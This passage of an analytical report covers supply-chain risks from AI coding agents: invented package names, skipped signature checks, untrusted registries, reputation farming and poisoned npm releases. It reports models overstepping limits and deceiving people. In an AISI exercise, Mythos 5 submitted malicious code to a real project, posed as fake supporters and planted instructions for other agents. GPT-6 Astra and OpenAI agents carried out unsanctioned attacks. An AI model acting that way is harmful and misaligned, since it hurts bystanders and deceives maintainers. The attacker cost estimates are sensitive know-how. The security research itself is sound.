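where π is the probability that the model now gives to the invented name, π₀ is the probability before retraining, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As π falls towards zero, so does the penalty, and the training stops pushing. Simpler methods that keep pushing can damage the rest of the model. When the model stops inventing names for a question, the program has it reword the question and continues with the new version, so that the model doesn't just memorise the right answers.

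On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. On a model with 16 billion parameters, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. The 40 test questions were rewordings of the 20 tasks used in training, so the improvement holds when the wording changes, but the test doesn't measure how well it carries over to new tasks.

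### Why checking that a name exists isn't enough

Looking up every name in the registry before installing it seems to be the simplest fix. *Slopsquatting*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, found that coding agents invented about half as many names as models without tools, and that adding live lookups reduced the number further, but not to zero. These results are rough because Park tested the agents by hand, on only the ten tasks that had caused the most trouble for the models.

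A lookup makes code more reliable but gives almost no protection during installation. If nobody has registered the invented name, the install would fail even without the lookup, and no malicious code would run. If an attacker has registered it, the lookup finds a package and the install goes ahead. Park calls this a false sense of security, and Spracklen and colleagues made the same point in 2024.

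Looking up package names is more useful earlier, when a model writes a name into a file that others will follow. If someone had checked the 47 generated skills before publishing them, they would have found that `react-codeshift` didn't exist, and the name might never have spread to 237 repositories while an attacker could still claim it.

Most of the fixes for models have the same weakness, because they also trust the registry's list. If an attacker's package is on the list, retrieval can offer it to the model. Unlearning could be worse, because the training would treat the package as valid and make the model more likely to suggest it. Churilov calls this "oracle poisoning" and says it should be rare if only about 1% of invented names are registered within six months. But that average may understate the risk, because attackers have the most reason to register the names that models suggest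 most often.

Using an older copy of the list would exclude recent slopsquats, but it would also exclude every legitimate package published since. To separate the two, a check has to examine the package as well as its name. Raj and Sahu try this with a two-step detector. It checks whether a package exists on PyPI, then runs a classifier on those that do, using ten features of the name and the registry's information about the package. With the detector, 76% of runs on 300 test prompts produced code without invented names.

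## What agents check before they install

Before installing a package, an agent can read its signature, look up the version's known flaws, or download the package without running it and inspect the code. In tests from 2026, agents rarely did any of this unless someone asked. They almost never looked for evidence that a package was genuine, and whether they noticed an attack depended largely on which detail the attacker had changed.

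### Signatures and attestations

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* is a preregistered study by Pengyin Shan, which means that Shan fixed the hypothesis, the conditions and the analysis before the first trial. Shan took six real research projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing, and made nine copies of each:

- an unmodified copy
- four copies that each added one kind of evidence: a software bill of materials, a signed release, a provenance attestation, or a file listing the project's official channels
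- two copies with a signature or attestation from an identity that the project didn't list
- a copy with all four kinds of evidence
- a copy in which the project's own descriptions of itself contradicted one another

In each trial, an agent had to install one of these copies inside a sandbox that recorded the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model that ran on an ordinary computer. Each model worked in two harnesses, only one of which asked for approval before every command. There were 1,920 trials.

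In nine trials (0.5%), an agent opened some of the evidence before deciding whether to install. Six of the nine then installed the project, and the other three ran out of turns or produced unreadable output first. All nine used Claude Sonnet 5, which opened evidence before deciding in 2.5% of its trials. No agent ran a command to verify a signature or an attestation.

Adding evidence made no detectable difference. Agents opened something in 8 of the 1,344 trials with added evidence and in none of the 384 trials with the unmodified copy, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). Four of the eight trials used copies with attestations, and none used copies with all four kinds of evidence. A signature from the wrong identity worked as well as one from the right identity because no agent checked far enough to tell them apart.

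The harness that asked for approval didn't help either. It had three positive trials, compared with six for the other harness. A script granted all 4,498 of its requests, so the comparison measures the effect of having to ask, but not what happens when a person refuses.

Shan also ran a smaller test of three more capable models. Claude Fable 5 opened no evidence in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol opened none in 72, and Kimi K2.6 opened some in 1 of 72. Fable's trials ended early because the study reached its spending limit of $100. The useful samples are smaller than these totals because half of the planned trials used the unmodified copy, which had no added evidence to open. GPT-5.6 Sol could have opened evidence in only 36 trials, and opening none in 36 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

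The setting also gave agents less reason to check than they might have in ordinary work. The user had supplied the project and asked the agent to install it, so the agent wasn't choosing between packages. Without a network connection, it couldn't compare the copy with the official release. The copy also contained the list of accepted signing keys, so anyone who tampered with the copy could have replaced both the list and the signature. An agent that installs a package by name from a registry may behave differently.

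Across both parts of the study, agents ran an install command in 1,779 of 2,114 trials, and 1,214 of those commands failed, nearly all because the sandbox couldn't download the project's dependencies. These failures don't explain the missing checks, because Shan measured what agents did before installing. The 156 of Sonnet's 360 trials that ended in unreadable output or hit the turn limit are a bigger concern, because some of those agents might have opened more evidence with more time. Qwen, by contrast, finished in about two turns on average, which left little chance of coming across a signature file.

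People rarely verify signatures either. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 practitioners from 13 organisations, most of them senior and some involved in projects that promote signing. All 18 said their organisations signed their own finished products, but only three reported verifying signatures on other people's packages. Only three saw a signature as a sign that a package's maintainer cared about security. Ordinary developers probably verify even less than this group.

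The practitioners also considered known vulnerabilities, a project's age and activity, and its score on an automated test of security practices when choosing packages. Some organisations scanned packages, rebuilt them from source or kept approved copies on their own servers. An agent working inside such an organisation would benefit from some of these measures without checking anything itself, though one working for a lone developer usually wouldn't.

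### Misspelled names and untrusted registries

Agents might ignore evidence in a package's favour but still notice signs of an attack. Bagmar and Saraf tested this in June 2026 with twelve scenarios, each a small, working Python project with something wrong in its setup instructions or supporting files. They asked agents to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the program loaded, and didn't mention security.

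The researchers tested nine pairs of harness and model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Copilot CLI ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. Cursor chose a model automatically. They counted an attack as caught if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing. A later warning didn't count, because malicious code may already have run by then.

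The table adds up the results for all nine pairs. It has thirteen rows because one scenario came in two versions.

| What was wrong | Runs that caught it | Pairs that caught it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name in the README | 268 of 270 | 7 |
| Misspelled name in the project's dependency list | 270 of 270 | 9 |
| Plausible variant of a name, usually with a hyphen or dot missing | 217 of 270 | 3 |
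| Misspelled name with an innocent explanation | 234 of 270 | 6 |
| README and dependency list disagree about a name | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| 377 misspelled names in one file | 44 of 90 | 3 |
| Error message that recommends installing a package | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| Company registry that also offers a fake version of a public package | 55 of 90 | 5 |
| Untrusted registry on the user's own machine | 17 of 90 | 1 |
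| Untrusted registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Untrusted registry named inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 | 1 |
| Build file that redirects installs to an untrusted registry | 30 of 90 | 2 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 |

Obvious misspellings rarely fooled the agents. Plausible variants fooled them more often, but half of all the failures in the first four rows came from Cursor, which tried to install the variant in 28 of 30 runs. Price and capability were poor predictors of which models would catch these variants. In Claude Code, the cheaper Haiku caught more of them than Sonnet did.

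Agents were much worse at noticing where a package came from. Python's standard installer lets a project name an additional registry, which companies use for their private packages. If both registries offer a package with the same name, the installer takes the higher version number. In one scenario, the README's instructions used an additional registry to install a private package. That registry also offered a fake version 99.0.0 of `pytest`, a popular testing tool. An agent that followed the README got the fake `pytest` along with the private package.

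Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models recognise misspellings because security warnings often discuss them, while instructions to use an additional registry are common and usually harmless. They found such instructions in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, so an agent that refused every additional registry would obstruct a lot of legitimate work. An agent has to investigate to tell a safe registry from a malicious one. Opus 4.8 sometimes did, and went to more trouble than most developers would. In Claude Code, it downloaded a suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that looked for passwords and keys, and refused to continue.

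As with malicious skills, these rates are higher than p because they cover only cases where someone asks an agent to set up a project whose files the attacker has edited, for example in a copy of a popular project or through a pull request that the maintainers accepted. In those cases, the attacker's share can be close to 100%.

The figures for misspelled names may also be slightly off. The names weren't on PyPI, so the installs couldn't succeed, and Bagmar and Saraf counted every attempt as a success for the attacker. In 68 of the 91 attempts, the agent corrected or reported the name afterwards. The failed install may have alerted it, which wouldn't happen if an attacker had registered the name. The agents' ability to recognize names also carried over poorly to npm. Opus caught a misspelling of the package `request` in every run, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it without comment.

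### The same model in another harness

To separate the harness's effect from the model's, Bagmar and Saraf ran Opus 4.8 on the same project in two harnesses. The project used an untrusted registry on the user's machine. Opus caught the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The advantage reversed in a different attack, where the untrusted registry had a public web address. Sonnet 4.6 caught it in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI and in none of 10 in Claude Code. So neither harness is safer against every attack, and test results for a model in one harness can be badly misleading about the same model in another.

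It's less clear which part of the harness matters. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause before each command in the first case and Copilot CLI's security instructions in the second. But switching harnesses changes the instructions, the tools and the order of steps at once. Their runs were also non-interactive, so nobody was using the pause to think. An experiment that changed one feature of a single harness at a time would show which part matters.

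An attacker's rehearsal should therefore use the victims' harness as well as their model. Even a short rehearsal can be very informative. Eight of the attack versions in the table each used a single project, which every pair set up ten times. In 56 of the 72 combinations of attack and pair, all ten runs ended the same way. Someone who tried the attack once would usually know what to expect from every user of that pair, at least with the same project and request. The results might not hold for other projects, because most of these attacks had only one example.

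### Versions with known flaws

Bagmar and Saraf tested agents on ten popular packages, each pinned to a version with a published vulnerability. The agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 mentioned the vulnerability afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned it.

Installing a vulnerable version is less serious than installing malware. The version contains a mistake that attackers may be able to exploit later, so a warning after installation still leaves time to upgrade. The agents were also following the project's own dependency list, as the user had asked. Most of them deserve more criticism for saying nothing about the vulnerability than for installing the version. Even when npm printed a security warning after an install, GPT-5.5 passed it on in only 1 of 20 cases, while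 Opus did so in all 20.

Models also pick old versions when they choose the version themselves. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside each package they used. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers included at least one version with a known vulnerability. For most models, more than 70% of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training cutoff, and for one model 91% were.

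The models tended to give the same version numbers. Three quarters of those given for Requests, a package for sending web requests, were 2.31.0, although the package has more than 50 releases. The typical version was released 9 to 31 months before a model's training data ended, probably because older releases appear in more tutorials and project files. For attackers, this is another kind of monoculture, since one flaw in a commonly chosen version can expose many unrelated projects.

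The headline range probably overstates the danger. Wang and colleagues sampled only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability. When a model gave no version, they counted the newest release as its choice, which is why the most common vulnerable choice was Django 6.0.1, a release newer than nearly all the models' training data. They also tested single answers, whereas an agent can look up a current version or let the package manager pick one.

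Looking up versions makes a large difference, according to Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) in *YUL*. They wrote 60 programming tasks, each designed around a widely used package that the task didn't name, and ran each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code chose an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs in which it added the package (29%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the OpenCode harness did so in 54 of 139 (39%). In most of the runs in which the agents didn't add the package, they wrote the feature without it.

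Thirty of each model's outdated choices involved GitHub Actions, reusable steps for automated builds. These have no package manager command that looks up the newest version, so both models wrote version numbers from memory, and these were outdated every time. Without GitHub Actions, the rates of outdated choices fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither model chose an outdated version on npm or PyPI, where the agents mostly let their tools find the newest release. Sharma and colleagues counted old versions without checking how many had vulnerabilities. The newest version isn't always the safest, because a new release may be poisoned.

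### What agents and people choose in real projects

Field data give much lower rates than the laboratory tests. Singla, Çakar and colleagues examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub projects (*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, 2026). They checked each added or updated version against the vulnerabilities already public at the time.

| | Agents | People |
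|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a fixed version was available | 87% | 83% |
| Of these, the fix required a major upgrade | 37% | 13% |
| Vulnerabilities removed minus vulnerabilities added | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people did. Their choices were also harder to repair because the fix more often required a major upgrade, which can break the program that uses the package. This fits the other studies' finding that models reproduce old versions from their training data. However, 23% of the vulnerabilities added in human pull requests had the most severe rating, compared with 12% in agents' pull requests.

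The last row of the table is the least reliable guide to how carefully each group works. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether agents and people were doing the same kinds of task, and their totals suggest they weren't. Human pull requests changed nearly ten dependencies on average, compared with fewer than two for agent pull requests. Some of the human pull requests were probably large maintenance updates, which remove many old vulnerabilities at once. An agent asked to add a feature would have had no reason to make such an update.

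The gap of 0.8 percentage points could have a similar explanation. A fairer test would give developers and agents the same project and the same request. The data also describe agents from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the comparison gives context for the laboratory results. In these projects, about 98% of the agents' choices had no publicly known vulnerability at the time, and some of people's choices had known vulnerabilities too.

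### People at the approval prompt

No comparable study has tested people on the twelve attack scenarios. Bagmar and Saraf cite indirect evidence that developers also miss untrusted registries and vulnerable versions. Agents may well be better than people at catching misspelled package names. Developers have long fallen for typosquatting, while the agents caught nearly every obvious misspelling in Python projects.

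A user watching an agent could still stop a bad install, but most seem to approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so we can't tell from this figure how many dangerous ones users approve. Anthropic also gave the figure while explaining why it had reduced the number of prompts. Still, the approve-everything script in Shan's study is closer to normal use than it first appears.

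*Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed developers who use tools that suggest their next code edit. The 269 usable responses indicated that developers often accept a suggestion because it looks plausible, without checking whether it's secure. The survey covered edits, not installs, but developers may judge a plausible package name in an install command just as quickly.

Agents add risk mainly where they replace someone who would have noticed a strange registry address, or where they make so many install decisions that even rare mistakes happen often. Security instructions and automatic checks before installation can reduce that risk.

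### Models that nobody has tested

Bagmar and Saraf tested models available in June 2026, and Shan's trials ended in early September. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, appears only in Sharma and colleagues' test of outdated versions. There seem to be no published results on any of these checks for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Newer models could do better, since Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every attack in the table except the vulnerable versions. But stronger models don't always check more. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in Shan's study, opened no evidence, although it declined to install the project in 6 of 50 trials, far more often than Sonnet 5. Claude Code also asks for approval less often by default now than when Bagmar and Saraf tested it, so even their results for older models may no longer hold. Repeating such tests needn't be expensive, as Shan's trials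 cost about ten cents each with Sonnet 5 and a dollar each with Fable 5.

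## The reputation of maintainers and contributors

Checking a package's name, version or signature doesn't help much if the attacker is one of its maintainers. Open source projects guard against this by letting people publish new versions only after they have done useful work for the project, often for years. Earning that access used to take a lot of skilled labour, and agents can now do some of it.

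### How one attacker earned trust

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 it turned out to contain a backdoor, hidden code that let an attacker take full control of affected machines. One of the project's maintainers, known only as Jia Tan, had added it.

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for scoring contributors, reconstructs the early history of the Jia Tan account. Someone opened the account on GitHub in January 2021 and joined XZ Utils that October, with almost no public work before then. Jia Tan made harmless contributions for a long time and eventually became a co-maintainer.

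Outside pressure helped the attackers gain a maintainer role. Lasse Collin had long maintained XZ Utils alone and without pay, and was struggling to keep up. In 2022, accounts with little or no history in the project complained on its mailing list about the slow pace and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Investigators widely suspect that the attackers ran these accounts too, though nobody has proved it. A later Linux Foundation alert lists both tactics as warning signs: little-known people who persistently ask to become maintainers, and endorsements from other unknown accounts, or "sock puppets".

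Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by luck when he noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to XZ Utils. Part of the backdoor was in a test file that people couldn't read as code, so reviewers had little chance of spotting it.

A record like Jia Tan's was good evidence of honesty because it was harder for an attacker to build than for an honest contributor. Honest contributors benefit from the work itself, for example by fixing a bug that bothered them or gaining experience to show an employer. An attacker gains nothing until the end and can lose years of work if a maintainer says no. Spence's theory of signals depends on this difference, but contributing now takes less effort for attackers too, because they can use agents.

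### What agents do to the cost

Attackers can also steal a reputation. In July 2018, an attacker obtained the npm login of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, and published malicious updates under that maintainer's name. Kalu and colleagues note that the account had no two-factor authentication. A third option is to invent supporters, who can't publish anything but can make a newcomer look welcome or a maintainer look unreasonable.

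The table gives rough labour costs for each, assuming that skilled labour costs $50 an hour and that agents do most of the work while a person supervises. All the hours and model costs are guesses.

| Method | Work without agents | Cost | Supervision with agents | Cost, including the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning a reputation | 10 hours a week for 130 weeks | $65,000 | 1 hour a week | $7,800 |
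| Stealing one | 2 hours on each of 100 maintainers, one of whom falls for it | $10,000 | 6 minutes per maintainer | $600 |
| Inventing supporters | Half an hour on each of 60 messages | $1,500 | 2 minutes per message | $130 |

If each install earns 50 cents, as in the earlier example, an attacker who built a reputation by hand would need 130,000 installs to break even, compared with 15,600 for one who used agents. A government that wants access to particular machines may value one install at far more than 50 cents, which is probably why XZ Utils was worth years of work. Cheaper labour matters more for ordinary criminals, who couldn't have afforded to build a reputation by hand.

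The result depends heavily on how much supervision agents need. If a person still has to do half the work, earning a reputation costs about $34,000, a little more than half the original amount.

Agents also don't shorten the 130 weeks, since maintainers decide how long they want to know someone before sharing control. But agents let one person build trust in many projects at once. Running one identity by hand takes 1,300 hours, which is enough time to supervise ten run by agents. If each identity had a 10% chance of becoming a maintainer, and the projects decided independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would succeed. However, ten similar identities are easier to notice than one, and exposing one could expose the rest.

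### An account with 103 pull requests

People were inflating their GitHub records before agents could do it for them. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024) warned maintainers about accounts that commented on or approved issues and pull requests that were already closed. This makes an account look involved in a project even though its owner has contributed nothing.

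In February 2026, an account called Kai Gritun got code accepted into open source projects. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the account appeared on GitHub on 1 February and soon had 103 open or completed pull requests in 95 projects, which led to 23 commits in 22 projects. Its GitHub profile didn't mention AI. The apparent link to AI came out only because Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for Socket, received an email from a sender who claimed to be an autonomous agent and offered to help.

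Socket called this reputation farming and argued that attackers could now build trust far faster than Jia Tan, who took years. But the contributions were harmless, and the motive was probably to find paid work. The account advertised paid help with OpenClaw, and TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes it as using its accepted contributions to solicit jobs.

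The comparison with XZ Utils is also limited, because getting one small fix into each of 22 projects is different from earning control of one of them. The accounts of Kai Gritun's activity mention no project that let it publish releases. The episode does show that an agent can produce the early part of a contributor's track record in days. That part has some value, because *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) finds that a contributor's reputation affects whether projects accept agent-written pull requests, as it does with code that people wrote. Developers in that study had most success using agents for routine work such as documentation and tests, which is also the easiest way for a newcomer to build a record.

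### A model that invented its own supporters

In the best-documented case of an agent inventing supporters, nobody had asked it to. This happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a security exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

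In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise, found an unrelated project and apparently took it for part of the task. It opened a pull request containing malicious code and described it as a fix for a crash. The agent also emailed the project's two maintainers under made-up identities, hid instructions for other people's coding agents in a bug report, and left a false message saying the pull request had been approved. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the timeline from AISI's technical report.

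A bystander who suspected the code ran it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this, then claimed from a second account to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Its reasoning shows that it timed the second comment to look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its verification. A maintainer rejected the pull request, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The sequence took about a day and a half.

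The invented supporters cost almost nothing, but they weren't enough, because none of the accounts had a history that would have made their opinions count and one person checked what the code did. In XZ Utils, the complaints about slow progress helped someone who had already done months of useful work. An attacker with agents could combine a patiently built record with invented supporters, which would be harder to resist than the hurried attempt in July. Agents can also reuse accounts. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used some that an earlier one had left behind.

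AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

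AISI (2026) followed up in October by investigating why the model had behaved this way. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), replayed the incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs with the most evidence, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It continued in 3 of 25 runs even when the researchers explicitly told it not to attack.

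They also built 100 simulated security exercises to see how often different models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
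| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have thought that no one could get hurt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model's attacks also included creating fake identities.

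These rates measure what models do without being told to attack, so they are weak evidence of how often an attack ordered by a criminal would succeed. They still matter for the economics because an agent that attacks a project to finish an unrelated task isn't weighing costs against income, so the break-even share doesn't deter it as it would an attacker who wants a profit.

Mythos 5 mostly gave up because of obstacles, such as failing to get an email address or pass GitHub's test for human users. This suggests that making accounts harder to create would be a partial defence against agents, though an attacker can pay a person to create the accounts and let agents run them.

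### When everyone can contribute at once

Registries and maintainers also have to deal with the volume of submissions. In May 2026, somebody flooded RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, with junk packages. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May, with smaller batches later that month and in June.

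Researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attribute the packages to a group of OpenAI agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, which is weak evidence because anyone could have put it there. The methods are stronger evidence because the packages fetched files in the same way as agents that had taken over a German wiki, and the June packages accessed 49 of the same files. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds this the most convincing evidence because OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

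*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) described the company as still investigating on 15 September. Agents given a benign task can still use harmful methods. Many of the packages used a documentation service to collect public records from British local councils, which could well have been a research assignment. But some also tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later.

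These packages didn't need anyone's trust because they were meant to move data, not attract users. The campaign matters for reputation because RubyGems responded by suspending new registrations for about four days, which shut out honest newcomers along with the agents.

Maintainers face a similar problem with contributions. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes volunteers whose inboxes are full of AI-written security reports that contain errors or lack details. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided to stop paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving a large number of such reports, according to a news article that *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites. Even good contributions take time to review. At 15 minutes each, reviewing Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests would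 have taken about 26 hours.

Willison (2026) describes an agent that publicly attacked a maintainer's reputation after the maintainer rejected its pull request. Whether or not anyone intended it, this resembles the pressure on Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils. Overworked maintainers have the most reason to welcome a helpful stranger, so the flood of agent contributions may also make it easier for attackers to gain their trust over time.

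In ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*, Larson proposes that platforms stop publicly crediting people who abuse the reporting system and limit how many security issues new users can report. Removing credit makes reputation farming less rewarding. The limit on new users would probably stop more spam, but it would also restrict honest newcomers.

### Would a reputation score work?

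Kalu and colleagues propose a more selective approach, the Actor Reputation Metric System (ARMS). When someone submits code, ARMS would give the project's maintainers a score for that person's security record and recommend how carefully to review the code. The researchers have not yet tested the design.

The score combines seven signals. Two concern what contributors have done, namely how serious the flaws in their code and dependencies were and how quickly they fixed them. The other five concern security settings in projects that the contributor controls, such as automatic code scanning and rules against unreviewed changes. In one version, the basic score is a weighted sum:

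R₀ = α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α₇S₇

Each S is a signal between 0 and 1, and each α is its weight. Work on widely used packages counts for more within each signal. The system then adjusts R₀ for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are to other developers, and compares the result with everyone else's.

An attacker could farm much of this reputation by creating a few projects and having an agent turn on every recommended setting. The five signals based on settings make up 71% of R₀ if all signals are weighted equally, which the paper lists as an option. The projects would count for little if nobody used them, but ARMS measures use by downloads, stars and forks (copies of a project), and downloads and stars are easy to fake. The adjustment for activity counts commits, issues and pull requests, and Kai Gritun produced dozens of these.

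Account age is harder to fake because it takes time, but an attacker can open a hundred accounts today and have agents keep them active for two years. An honest developer who finds a bug usually wants to fix it this week, so a waiting period can hinder a newcomer more than an attacker who planned ahead.

Kalu and colleagues argue that ARMS would have given Jia Tan a low score because the account was new and had little public history. The account fit that description in October 2021, but so do many honest beginners. By early 2024, when the score mattered most, the account was three years old and had been used for more than two years of work on an important package, so its score would probably have been high. Kalu and colleagues concede that reputation systems don't work against people who deliberately build trust over time. They add that such attacks take a lot of resources, but agents reduce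 the amount needed.

ARMS does not cover stolen accounts, since a thief inherits the victim's score. Thieves could also use a widely adopted score to choose which accounts to steal, which is one reason to keep scores private, as the paper advises.

Suppose 10,000 newcomers offer code and ten of them are attackers. A reputation score that flags 90% of the attackers and 20% of the honest newcomers would flag nine attackers and 1,998 honest people. If each flag leads to half an hour of extra review, maintainers would spend about 1,000 hours, or roughly 110 hours per attacker flagged. If farming reputation helps six of those nine attackers avoid a flag, the figure rises to more than 330 hours. These rates are invented, but under almost any realistic assumptions the score would flag more honest people than attackers.

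That might be reasonable for the Linux kernel but not for a hobby project, and Kalu and colleagues suggest using ARMS only for critical software. They also recommend extra checks instead of rejection for people with short histories, and treating missing information as unknown, not as a bad sign. They still expect some people to contribute less if they know a system is scoring them. Their plan lets contributors decide whether to share their records, which is good for privacy, but someone with a bad record could decline or open a new account and look like any other beginner.

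Vouching, where an established contributor endorses a new one, would favor newcomers who know someone in the project over those who don't. It would also give attackers a new target, since they need only one careless person to vouch for them, and Kai Gritun had already worked with maintainers in 22 projects. If newly accepted members can vouch for others, an attacker who gets in can then vouch for a whole group of invented supporters. Holding people responsible for those they vouch for would help, but it would also discourage them from vouching for strangers. Cryptographic identity could show that the same person is behind two contributions, but not whether that person is honest.

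Kalu and colleagues say that an agent's reputation would have to apply to a particular version, because agents change quickly. Versions can differ greatly. In AISI's results, the rate of attempted attacks was 60% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. An account that switches models keeps its name and history, even though a different model did the earlier work.

A contributor's record is more useful for deciding whose work to review first than for deciding whose work to accept without review. Kalu and colleagues suggest requiring two people to review each change that a low-scoring contributor makes to an important project. If the same rule applied to everyone who can publish a release, it would need no score, and an attacker would also have to deceive or control a second maintainer. But a second maintainer can be hard to find. XZ Utils, for example, had only Lasse Collin before Jia Tan arrived.

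## Poisoned releases and the time before they are caught

A poisoned release of a popular package inherits the stars, downloads and maintainer's reputation that the package already has, so the attacker doesn't need to fake them.

In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. The packages together have more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The added code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any web application that loaded it. An agent that compared chalk with its rivals on popularity and reputation would still have picked chalk, which is normally a reasonable choice.

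The malicious versions were available for about two hours. The attacker already wins a large share of install decisions (p), so income depends mainly on the time before removal (T).

### How Shai-Hulud spread

Shai-Hulud is a worm, meaning malware that spreads by copying itself, and it appeared on npm in September 2025. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how it worked once it was running on a developer's machine:

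1. It searched the machine for GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services.
2. It sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository.
3. It logged in to npm as the developer.
4. It added malicious code to the developer's other packages and published them as new versions.

Anyone who installed a poisoned version could become the next source of the worm. The attacker had to break into only a few accounts, and each additional package then took almost no extra work. GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

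A second version followed on 24 November. It changed the packages' version numbers to make the releases look like ordinary updates, according to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025). Datadog Security Labs estimated that it stole data from more than 500 GitHub users in over 150 organisations, and called this a lower bound.

Victims' accounts show that some of the packages stayed up for hours. Chehab reports in *Root Cause Analysis* that the worm hijacked 17 packages from Postman, a developer tools company, and that the last one came down after about six hours. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, packages from the analytics company PostHog were dangerous from 04:11 to 09:30 UTC.

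The campaign outlasted these packages. An engineer at the software company Trigger.dev installed an infected package at about 20:27, more than 16 hours after the first ones appeared. Datadog saw no newly infected packages after 18:00, so the engineer's package had probably been available for at least two and a half hours.

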